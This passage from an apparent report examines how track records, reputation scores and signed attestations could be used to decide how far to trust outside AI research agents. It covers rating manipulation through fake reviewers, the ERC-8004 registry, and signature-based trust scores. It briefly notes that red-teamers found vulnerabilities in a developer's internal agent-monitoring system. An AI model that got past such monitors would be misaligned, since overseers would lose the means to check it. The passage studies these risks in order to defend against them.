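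A record used to predict performance therefore belongs to the combination of model version, scaffold version, instructions, tools and settings. The operator needs a separate record, covering, for example, how quickly it finds faults and whether it announces changes. That record still applies when the model is replaced. The head can use it to judge how well the operator looks after the agent, but not whether the next experiment is correct.

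### Inheriting a record at a discount

Taken strictly, this would reset the record whenever someone edited a line of the instructions, and no agent would ever have much of a record. A compromise is to let the new version inherit part of the old one's record. If the old version had *S* successes and *F* failures, the laboratory chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and raises the probability of that record to the power *w*:

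(*q*^*S* × (1 − *q*)^*F*)^*w* = *q*^(*wS*) × (1 − *q*)^(*wF*)

Here *q* is reliability, as before. The formula adds *wS* successes and *wF* failures to the prior, and statisticians call the result a power prior. With 950 successes in 1,000 tasks and a weight of 0.1, the new version starts with 95 successes and 5 failures. With a uniform prior, the estimated reliability is 94%, with a 95% range of 89% to 98%.

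The weight matters most when the new version is worse. Suppose it succeeds in only 80 of its first 100 tasks:

| Weight | Inherited successes and failures | Estimate on the first day | Estimate after 80 successes in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 19 and 1 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 95 and 5 | 94% | 87% |
| 1 | 950 and 50 | 95% | 94% |

With full inheritance, the laboratory would still put the agent's reliability at 94% after watching it fail one task in five.

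Giving this record a weight of 0.1 means assuming that the reliability of successive versions typically differs by about two percentage points, because that is the spread of the resulting distribution. If versions typically differ by five points, the old record is worth only about 18 tasks, a weight of about 0.02. A longer record would still be worth about 18 tasks, since more results from the old version can't show how much the new one differs. A fixed weight therefore gives very long records too much credit. At 0.1, 100,000 pooled results would count as 10,000 inherited tasks, so the laboratory should also cap the number of inherited tasks.

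Measuring how much versions differ takes data from many updates, and one laboratory might see four a year. The developer has results from many customers and knows what it changed, but it would like a good record to get a high weight and a bad record a low one. An outside evaluator with access to many operators' records would be better placed. Whoever sets the weight should do so before any results from the new version arrive, and apply it equally to successes and failures.

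The laboratory can gather some evidence itself by giving the new version 100 old tasks. Suppose the new version fails nine that the old version had passed. The old version might fail seven of those nine if it tried again, so the laboratory has to rerun it too, a comparison that Kaplan calls a null test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives an example in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

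If the comparison finds real losses, the laboratory could keep the old version for the tasks where it does better, but recognising those tasks in advance is difficult. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The old model got some of those requests wrong that the new one would have got right, so only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

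### How replacement limits the evidence

Suppose a busier agent does 50 graded tasks a week and the developer replaces it after 13 weeks, when it has 650 results. If all of them are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on its failure rate. The laboratory reaches this figure only on the day the agent is replaced, and halfway through the 13 weeks the limit is still about 0.9%. Meeting the laboratory's own requirement of 0.2% for the most important results would take 30 weeks of clean work.

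Late corrections make this worse. If the laboratory waits 90 days for errors to be found, almost none of the agent's grades will be final before the agent is gone, because thirteen weeks is only 91 days.

Inheritance helps only a little. If every version has a clean record and passes on a tenth of its total, including what it inherited, the total levels off at 650 / (1 − 0.1), or about 720 tasks. To reach 1,500, each version would have to pass on about 57%. That much is very hard to justify when the failure limit is 0.2%, because an update that newly breaks one task in 400 would exceed the limit by itself. The laboratory could instead keep the old version for longer, if the developer still offers it, but it would then give up whatever the new model does better.

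### A thousand copies

Copies seem to solve the problem of time, since 1,000 of them could do 1,000 tasks in a day. But they have the same weights and usually the same instructions, so a fault in one is a fault in all. If the failures of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* results is as uncertain as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If each copy fails 5% of the time and the correlation between failures is *ρ* = 0.05, then when one copy fails, the chance that another fails rises from 5% to just under 10%. Even this small correlation makes 1,000 results equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. A million results would also be equivalent to about 20, because the formula never gives more than 1/*ρ*. If 1,000 copies worked for a day without a failure, their record would support an upper limit of roughly 14% on the failure rate, compared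 with 0.3% if their failures were independent.

The right value of *ρ* depends on what the copies are doing. If each one works on a different problem for a different laboratory, *ρ* may be close to zero. Their results are then nearly as useful as 1,000 tasks by a single agent for estimating how well this version does that mix of work. The correlation is higher when many copies use the same dataset, broken tool or misleading instruction, and highest when they all attempt the same task, since most outcomes don't change on a rerun.

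An operator can estimate *ρ* by checking how much failures cluster. Suppose the operator groups tasks into batches of 20 that share a dataset or a day, and 5% of all tasks fail. The number of failures per batch would have a variance of 0.95 if failures were independent, and about 1.85 if *ρ* were 0.05.

Clustering also makes errors harder to handle. At a 5% failure rate, 1,000 daily tasks produce an average of 50 errors a day. But there might be only a few errors a day for weeks, then several hundred at once when a shared tool breaks, which would overwhelm reviewers who can handle 50 a day.

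### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

So far the laboratory has known which agents are related. An outside operator could hide this relationship, for example by renaming an agent that has a bad record, which is very easy to do with software. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a community loses when its members can freely change their names.

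In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each period, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Each period, a fraction *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating the offender in the next round, but if players can change names freely, the offender escapes by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that a community can still mostly cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that established players will sometimes cheat them. The dues have to be just large enough that a cheater loses as much by starting again as it gained by cheating, which is 1 point. With *α* = 0.1, an established player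 has to cheat about 58% of the newcomers it meets.

These dues fall on honest newcomers too, and the community loses a fraction *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would give. That is about 5% when players stay for ten periods on average, and 14% when they stay for four. Faster turnover therefore increases the loss from distrust, which is a problem for agents that developers replace every few months.

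Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues. Established players have to be clearly better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers, and taking points from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Punishing newcomers only after someone has cheated would be fairer, but in a large community somebody slips up almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always be punished anyway.

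This is a theory of incentives, so it applies to operators more readily than to models. But free renaming also makes failures harder to predict. Suppose 90% of new names belong to honest newcomers that fail 5% of the time, and 10% belong to renamed agents that fail 30% of the time. The laboratory can't tell them apart, so it has to treat every newcomer as failing 7.5% of the time. If a review takes one hour, the laboratory could let a newcomer it knew to be honest skip review whenever it would lose less than 20 hours to an error. When it can't tell which newcomers are honest, that limit falls to about 13 hours.

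An entry fee for each new name would replace the dues, but it would affect people unequally. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a fee bothers wealthy players a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee large enough to deter the wealthy would take more than 100 points from a poor player, and a lifetime of cooperation is worth only about 10. A university group that runs one agent might face a similar disadvantage compared with a large company.

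### Tying an agent to its operator

The alternative is to make names harder to abandon. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a signed "passport" for every running copy of an agent. The passport lists the agent's version, the issuing authority, an expiry date and the person or organisation the agent acts for. Under the proposal, services would trust new identities less than established ones, so an established agent would lose trust by changing its name. Few services could check a passport today. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents, and 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check.

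The laboratory should pool the results of identical copies into one track record. If each copy had its own, a thousand copies would have a thousand short records, and a fault found in one would be missing from the other 999. The laboratory should use each copy's separate identity only to trace errors. In an investigation, separate identities show which copy did what, and the issuer can revoke one without stopping the rest.

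*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), another draft for the same body, attaches behaviour scores between 0 and 1 to an agent's identity. New agents start at 0.5. The system can't recommend more authority until an agent has completed 20 sessions, and a person must approve any increase. But a new identity resets the record, so an operator whose agent has scores below 0.5 gains by registering it again. Waiting may also work, because one clause has low scores drift back up towards 0.5 while an agent is idle, although another forbids any score to rise without new evidence. The draft also has no rule for an operator who puts a new model behind an old identity. This is the opposite problem to whitewashing, because an untested model inherits a good record.

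Both drafts create privacy risks. Sharif's sample passport includes a user's email address, and the agent carries the passport with every action, so each service learns whom the agent works for. Two services could share what they learn, and a competitor that ran a scientific database might guess what a laboratory was working on. Sato warns that an agent's record may count as personal data under European law if the agent belongs to an identifiable person, and that linking its sessions can reveal when people work and what they do. Sato's draft therefore restricts who may see the record.

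Friedman and Resnick describe a way to make names permanent without revealing who is behind them. An intermediary issues each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given community. The applicant creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it by multiplying it by a random number, and signs the request with their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has never had an identifier and signs the disguised key. The applicant removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. Other members can see that the identifier is genuine, but nobody, including the intermediary, can tell whose it is.

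For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, since an operator can make as many agents as it likes. Even then, someone could get a second identifier by setting up a new company. An identifier that covers all scientific databases makes a bad record harder to escape than one that covers a single database, but it also lets observers link more of a laboratory's activities.

The anonymity of a once-in-a-lifetime identifier also prevents anyone from finding the operator to demand compensation or an explanation, although the operator can still lose its reputation. That may be acceptable for an agent that searches public papers, but a laboratory that lends an outside agent its credentials will want to know who the operator is and how to contact them.

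## How reputation scores are computed and manipulated

The laboratory needs a security audit of its computing cluster, and an outside operator offers an agent for the job. Nobody at the laboratory has used the agent, so its only track record is what other customers have reported. A reputation system has to turn those reports into a score the laboratory's head can use, and its formula also determines how hard a good score is to fake.

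### A score with a memory

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a formula that later systems reuse. An agent with *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones scores (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2), the same reliability estimate that the beta-binomial model gave for the laboratory's own agent. Seven good ratings and one bad one give a score of 80%.

Because agents change, Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the old totals by *λ* before it adds each new rating. With *λ* = 0.9, the latest rating counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, and one from ten tasks earlier as 0.35. Suppose an agent succeeds 100 times in a row and then fails 10 times in a row because its operator has swapped the model:

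| Forgetting factor | Score after 100 successes | Score after 10 failures | Limit for a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Without forgetting, the agent still has a respectable score after ten straight failures. A forgetting factor of 0.9 exposes the change quickly, but the score then effectively counts only about ten tasks, so even an agent that never fails can't score above 92%. To reach the 99.8% that the laboratory wants for its most important results, the factor has to be at least 0.998. The score then counts about 500 tasks, or five months of the laboratory's work, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

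Forgetting also helps operators hide failures. With a factor of 0.9, the agent in the example needs only 34 successes to get back to 90%, and those could be trivial jobs for a friend. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to give more weight to ratings from valuable transactions. If the laboratory weighted ratings by the hours at stake, a five-hour experiment would count a hundredth as much as a 500-hour project.

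*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a version called Cairn, in which ratings lose weight over time instead. With a half-life of 30 days, 100 successes followed by 90 idle days count as 12.5 successes, and the score falls from 99% to 93%. Cairn also reports how much evidence is behind each score, so a customer can distinguish an unrated agent from one with mixed reviews, although both score about 50%.

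These formulas assume that the ratings are real. An agent with ten good and ten bad ratings scores 50%, but if its operator adds 30 good ratings from invented customers, it scores 79%. This is called a Sybil attack. Jøsang and Ismail rely on a separate mechanism to authenticate participants and stop them from changing identities. They also mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other.

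Like Sato's draft, the beta formula starts every newcomer at 50%, which rewards whitewashing by agents with lower scores. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that an older system, Sporas, instead starts newcomers at the lowest possible score. However, this makes honest newcomers look as bad as the worst agent in the system.

### Weighting each rating by the rater's standing

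One way to resist fake customers is to give their ratings less weight. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, a good rating from someone with five good ratings and no bad ones counts as 0.63 of a full rating, and one from someone with no ratings counts as nothing. But fake customers can rate each other first to gain weight, so a better method has to work out everyone's reputation at once.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, did this for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from each other's computers and some of the files are fakes. Each participant *i* counts its good dealings with participant *j*, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces any negative total with zero. Dividing by the sum of its totals gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The algorithm then repeats this calculation until the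 scores *t* stop changing:

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × (*c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + *c*₂ⱼ*t*₂ + …) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

The bracket adds up everyone's trust in *j*, weighted by each truster's own score. The last term gives a fixed share *a* of all trust to a few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's designers. The value *p*ⱼ is *j*'s fraction of that share, which is zero for anyone who isn't pre-trusted.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, and two dishonest operators, X and Y, hire agents from one another. A gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to X, whose agent once did a decent job for it. B gives all its trust to A, and X and Y give all theirs to each other. If *a* is zero, trust flows from A to X at every step and never comes back, so X and Y end up with all of it. If A is pre-trusted and *a* is 0.2, the scores settle at 41% for A, 26% for B, 18% for X and 15% for Y.

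The two dishonest operators still have a third of the trust, a large share to earn from one decent job, but extra identities no longer help them. If X replaced Y with 1,000 fakes, the group's total would still be 33%, because trust can reach the group only through A's 20%. Raising *a* to 0.5 would cut that total to 12.5%, but the scores would then depend more on whoever chose A as the trusted party.

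Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks. When 40% of participants sent only fake files and vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without the algorithm and about 10% with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest participants who passed them on by mistake.

In a network with 20 attackers and 53 honest participants, the attackers had the greatest effect when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. They did better still when some of them acted as "spies", who sent only good files and used their standing to vouch for partners who sent only fakes. This took about 400 good files to spread 5,000 fakes, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker sent both. The spies exploit EigenTrust's basic assumption that those who do good work also give honest ratings.

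EigenTrust also has no defense against a participant who sends one virus in every 100 files. This case is closest to the laboratory's worry about an agent that does good work for months and then leaks a password.

The scores are also hard to use in deciding when the laboratory can skip review. They are shares of a total, so they rank agents but don't show how often any of them fails. EigenTrust also adds nothing when all the grades come from one source. *MiniRep* (2026) uses it as a baseline for weighting AI agents in a debate, and gives every agent's row of trust values the same feedback, so the raters all agree and their standing makes no difference. The same would be true of the laboratory's own record, where one researcher gives all the grades.

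### What buyers and raters do in practice

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. The dealer prepared matched pairs of lots, and a random device chose which lot in each pair went on sale under the dealer's usual name and which under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. The same person ran all the accounts, so the premium was for the record alone. The lower prices under new names are a real example of the disadvantage honest newcomers face when anyone can easily take a new name.

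In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay new sellers. This is surprising because eBay sellers got negative ratings only 1% of the time, and such a rare signal should be informative. Perhaps buyers didn't look, because eBay had no way to search for negative comments. The experiments covered one dealer and one inexpensive kind of product, and earlier observational studies had conflicting results. In one, a third negative rating cut the price of collectible coins by 11%.

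Ratings can still reveal a lot. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data, and the model predicted a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. That is encouraging for telling good sellers from bad ones, but an agent that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.1% would both usually have no failures after 25 tasks.

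Ratings also become less informative as raters lower their standards. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of the rise, but an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35% to 45% of it in one marketplace to lower standards. Under a new feedback system in that marketplace, raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public.

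Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to raters' reluctance to harm the people they rate. As averages rise, a merely good rating starts to look like a complaint, which pushes the next rater to go higher still. Raters have no need to feel sorry for an AI agent, but their grades also affect people at the laboratory. Recording a serious error may bring back an hour of review for every task and embarrass the colleague who set up the agent. Researchers would probably grade more honestly if individual grades were kept private.

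### Avoiding hard cases

Even honest grades can change which work gets done. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare these states with others. The study followed all heart attack patients, not only those who had surgery, because surgeons who turn away the sickest patients improve their own figures without making anyone healthier.

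The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but surgeons also shifted towards healthier patients. The overall result was higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients. The published rates already accounted for how ill patients were, but surgeons could still select healthier patients because a doctor at the bedside can see things that the statistical adjustment leaves out.

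A score for research agents creates the same temptation for operators. Suppose a typical agent fails 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. One agent does 100 easy tasks and fails 2. Another does 50 easy and 50 hard tasks and fails 9. Their beta scores are 97% and 90%, so customers would choose the first. But a typical agent would have failed 11 of the second agent's tasks, so the second agent is better than average and the first is only typical.

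An operator can raise its agent's score by refusing hard tasks. Comparing actual with expected failures corrects for this if someone rates each task's difficulty in advance, but only for the difficulty the rating captures. The same limit applies to surgeons' records. An operator that can read a request before accepting it may notice that the data are messy, while the record describes the task only as "familiar dataset, two hours". The record should therefore include refused tasks, so that customers can see how often an agent turns work down.

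### A public registry of AI agents

AI agents already have a public reputation system, and its first few months went badly. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party can rewrite. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, and has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its services.
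- The reputation registry stores customers' ratings. Each is a number with up to two labels for what it measures, and the customer can attach a file with evidence.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as someone rerunning the agent's work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It leaves out the validation registry, which nobody had yet deployed on any of the three.

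| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description with at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers who appear coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspect ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

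Most registrations are placeholders. Only 3% to 15% have a valid description and declare a service, and declaring a service doesn't prove that it is running. Among agents with a usable description, the share that advertises data, research or analytics ranges from 0.2% on BNB Smart Chain to 7.3% on Base.

Removing the suspect ratings would leave about 82% of rated agents across the three blockchains with no ratings. Among agents that still had ratings, the suspect ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. So a customer couldn't correct for the manipulation by subtracting the same number of points from every agent's score.

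Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts first received money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since a company might set up accounts for many honest customers, and the percentages could be too high. But other evidence points to automated ratings. The largest groups gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, and one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. About 99% or more of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

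Manipulation is also extremely cheap. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and the contract allows almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent that particular trick, but the median agent would still need only one extra top rating to reach 90. At the median, a rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

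Even if every rating were honest, the average wouldn't be meaningful, because reviewers use different scales. Some rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, and hundreds of "ratings" on Base are an agent's revenue in dollars.

The standard's designers anticipated part of this. They never offered the plain average as a trust score, and they expected other companies to build services that select trustworthy reviewers. Those services don't exist yet. An older draft published by Ethereum limited scores to the range 0 to 100 and required an agent to authorise each reviewer, but included a warning that Sybil attacks would still be possible. Authorisation would stop strangers from sabotaging an agent, but an operator could authorise its own fake customers. In the deployed version, an agent's owner can't rate it but can get around that by opening a new account.

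Xiong and colleagues' recommendations include using medians, requiring proof of a payment or task, and limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder. Proof of payment alone may be weak, because an operator can pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. They also suggest that reviewers put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. This looks harder to evade, but someone has to judge the dispute.

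So far little money is at stake. The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents, and the study doesn't show that manipulated scores caused anyone a loss. Still, its findings show that a laboratory shouldn't hire an auditor based on an ERC-8004 score.

### Designs meant to do better

Tomašev and colleagues outline three models of reputation for agents. A permanent ledger records an agent's task outcomes, the resources it used and any rules it broke. A web of trust consists of signed credentials in which one party vouches for a particular skill of another. Behavioural metrics score how an agent worked, for example whether it followed procedure and explained its reasoning clearly.

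Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each entry records how strictly the work was checked, from automatic analysis (the least strict) to expert review (the most strict). Software uses the relevant card to decide which jobs an agent may take, how much access it gets and how closely to check it. Agents also put up collateral, which they can lose for poor work.

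AgentReputation gives an example similar to the laboratory's search for an auditor. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, and 10 security audits that were checked only by automatic scanners. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks with 88% success, and 30 security audits with 85% success under expert review. A single overall score would favour the first agent. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, AgentReputation ignores the debugging records and chooses the second agent.

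| Design | Fault it addresses | Fault that remains | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ledger | Operators deleting bad results | False ratings become permanent too | ERC-8004 is a partial test, with poor results |
| Web of trust | Ratings from unknown parties; scores that mix different skills | Good workers who vouch dishonestly | EigenTrust, a related idea, worked against most attacks in simulations |
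| Behavioural metrics | Good results reached by bad methods | Agents may learn to look careful | No trial |
| AgentReputation | Scores that mix skills or levels of checking | Collusion between agents and checkers | A hypothetical example only |

Separate cards seem clearly right for the laboratory's decision, but they make every record shorter. With 30 audits and 85% success, the second agent's true reliability could be anywhere from about 67% to 93%, so its record is weak evidence for trusting it with $10 million.

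Ignoring other types of work probably wastes information. An agent that keeps misreading instructions while debugging is likely to misread them during an audit too. The laboratory could give debugging tasks a small weight on the security card, just as a new version can inherit part of an old version's record. Someone would have to measure how well performance in one kind of work predicts performance in another.

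Chishti and colleagues also leave open how to quantify the strictness of a check. They rank expert review above automated tests, but computing a score requires deciding whether one expert review is worth two passed tests or fifty, and that decision could easily change which agent gets the job.

### Early luck in Research City

An agent's reputation can determine whether it gets the next job. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a running system in which AI agents compete for computing time. It has had about 10,000 agents in all, including a few hundred "principal investigators" that have lasting identities and records and direct groups of other agents.

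One person, called the mayor, issues calls for proposals and sets the budget. Each principal investigator in an invited lab either writes a proposal or explains why the work isn't worth doing, and the system records these refusals. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The highest-ranked proposals get computing time. By the time of the paper, labs had submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens had become projects.

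An agent's reputation in Research City depends on whether its projects succeed, which can be hard to determine. One lab reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing, but other labs that tested the claim got conflicting results. Records can also contain someone else's work. In one project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results.

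Suppose the judges can see reputations, and two equally good agents compete for a long series of grants. Every grant leads to a success, and each agent's chance of winning the next one is

(its own successes + 1) / (all successes + 2)

Two equally good competitors have the same chance of winning the first grant, but the winner then has a two in three chance of getting the second. If it wins again, its chance rises to three in four. Over a long series, each competitor's share of the grants settles at a stable value, but every value is equally likely at the start, and on average the leader ends up with 75% of the grants. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the leader was three times as good.

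Always choosing the agent with the best score is even worse. Suppose two agents that are both 90% reliable do one task each. One succeeds and scores 67%, while the other fails and scores 33%. If the laboratory always uses the higher scorer, the unlucky agent will almost certainly never get another task, so nobody will find out that it is just as good. Kamvar and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated 20 honest participants and always downloaded from the most trusted one available. One participant, different in each run, came to supply almost everything it could. Choosing at random in proportion to trust spread the work much more evenly.

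Asaria and colleagues expect this compounding of early success, known as the Matthew effect, to appear as soon as reputation affects funding. Their design therefore combines visible reputations with a lottery among proposals near the funding line. For example, a call with money for 8 of 20 proposals might fund the top 5 outright and draw the other 3 at random from the next 7. A small bonus for a famous name would no longer decide who gets the last few grants, but it could still lift a proposal into the top 5, so the lottery only weakens the effect.

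Nobody knows how wide the lottery band should be. A wider band gives more chances to agents with unlucky records but also funds more weak proposals. Research City's designers could test several widths by changing the rules and rerunning the competition, but they haven't reported doing so. They also haven't compared the whole system with a simpler one that uses the same amount of computing.

Entering a lottery more often also improves the odds of winning. Writing a proposal takes an agent almost no effort, and one small call in Research City drew nearly 100 proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging an application fee or limiting the number of proposals from each lab. A limit can work in Research City because the mayor set up the labs and knows which agents belong to which. In an open registry like ERC-8004, an operator could get around the limit by registering a hundred labs.

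## Attestations by auditors and certifiers

An operator can invent customers to praise its agent, but a false audit requires a forged signature or a careless or dishonest auditor. The laboratory already has one signed statement in which an auditor vouches that its agent's developer logs every action the agent takes and employs people to follow up alerts. The statement is probably true, but the head of the laboratory could easily read too much into it.

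### The parts of an attestation

The statement has seven parts (the details are invented):

| Part | The laboratory's example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | An auditing firm that the developer chose and paid |
| Subject | The developer of the agent |
| Claim | The developer logs every action the agent takes and employs people to follow up alerts |
| Evidence examined | Logs from five days in February, a staff list and two interviews |
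| Date | Signed on March 10 |
| Expiry | One year after signing |
| Revocation | The firm lists withdrawn statements on its website |

The statement is about the developer, so it doesn't cover how the laboratory has set up the agent. It is also narrow enough to be true of a developer whose staff close every alert without reading it.

Five days of logs is weak evidence that "every action" is logged. If logging fails on one day in 20, five days picked at random will all look complete about 77% of the time. If the developer picked the days, it could have left out any with gaps it knew about.

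The logs date from February, and the statement expires in March of the next year. A developer that replaces its model every 13 weeks would use about four models in that time. Revoking the statement helps only if the head checks the firm's list, because a withdrawn statement looks the same as a valid one.

### Which model, which tests, which safeguards

An "independently verified" badge could mean that someone confirmed which model ran, which tests it passed, or that its developer's safeguards work. These claims need different evidence, and none implies the others.

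Hardware can help show which model ran. In remote attestation, a security chip in the server computes and signs a hash of the software that the server loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Customers who compared hashes would notice if a provider put new weights behind an old name, though they wouldn't learn whether the new weights were better. The hash also has to cover more than the weights. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 didn't change the model's weights, so a hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same.

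Readers of test results need to know who ran the tests. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). The evidence came mainly from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this, so a careful reader can see that the summary is partly an expert's interpretation of the developer's numbers.

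Safeguards are the hardest to certify, because someone has to try to get past them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes in a related item that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting the live system, but that METR hasn't verified the patches.

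Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its defences against chemical and biological misuse. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. An auditor who asked only whether Anthropic used such classifiers would probably have missed the gap too.

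The laboratory needs both of the first two claims, because a test result is useless if the hired agent runs a different model from the one tested. Evidence about safeguards doesn't show whether the agent's research is sound. Good monitoring might catch an agent that copies a password, but it is unlikely to catch one that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

### What a signature proves

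An issuer signs a document digitally with a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the document and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if someone has changed a single character of the document or signed it with another key.

A valid signature therefore proves origin (the holder of the key signed this text) and integrity (nobody has altered it since). It doesn't prove that the text is true. The signature is just as valid if the auditor misread the logs or took a bribe, or if a thief signed with the auditor's stolen key.

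Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, applies signatures to reputation scores. AGTP is a proposed protocol for AI agents, and this early draft describes a "trust score" from 0 to 1 that an issuer computes for an agent and signs as part of the agent's identity document. Software that receives the document must make four checks before it relies on the score:

- The issuer's signature is valid.
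- The score is between 0 and 1.
- The issuer computed it recently enough for the action in question.
- The issuer is one that the recipient accepts.

A completely wrong score could pass all four checks. The fourth comes closest to testing whether the score is correct, but how well it does so depends on why the recipient accepts that issuer.

The draft's sample document doesn't give a recipient enough information to reconstruct its overall score. That score is 0.78, with components of 0.95 for the agent's origins, 0.80 for evidence about the software it runs, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. The unweighted average of these is 0.825, but the issuer may weight them however it likes, so 0.78 is legitimate. Hood recommends that issuers publish their methods, but also describes the scoring algorithm as the issuer's intellectual property and competitive advantage, which would give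 an issuer a reason to publish as little as possible.

Hood recommends accepting a score up to 24 hours old when an agent only reads data, and up to 30 seconds old when it makes a payment. The timestamp records when the issuer computed the score, so a recent score doesn't mean that anyone has examined the agent's work recently. An issuer could recompute the score every five minutes from grades that are three months old. This matters a lot for research, because serious errors can take months to surface.

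In this draft, past behaviour means things like how often the agent exceeded its permissions or budget and how long it has been in service. An agent that stayed within its limits could do well even if it got every result wrong. Issuers may add their own components, including one for research quality, but someone would then have to grade the research.

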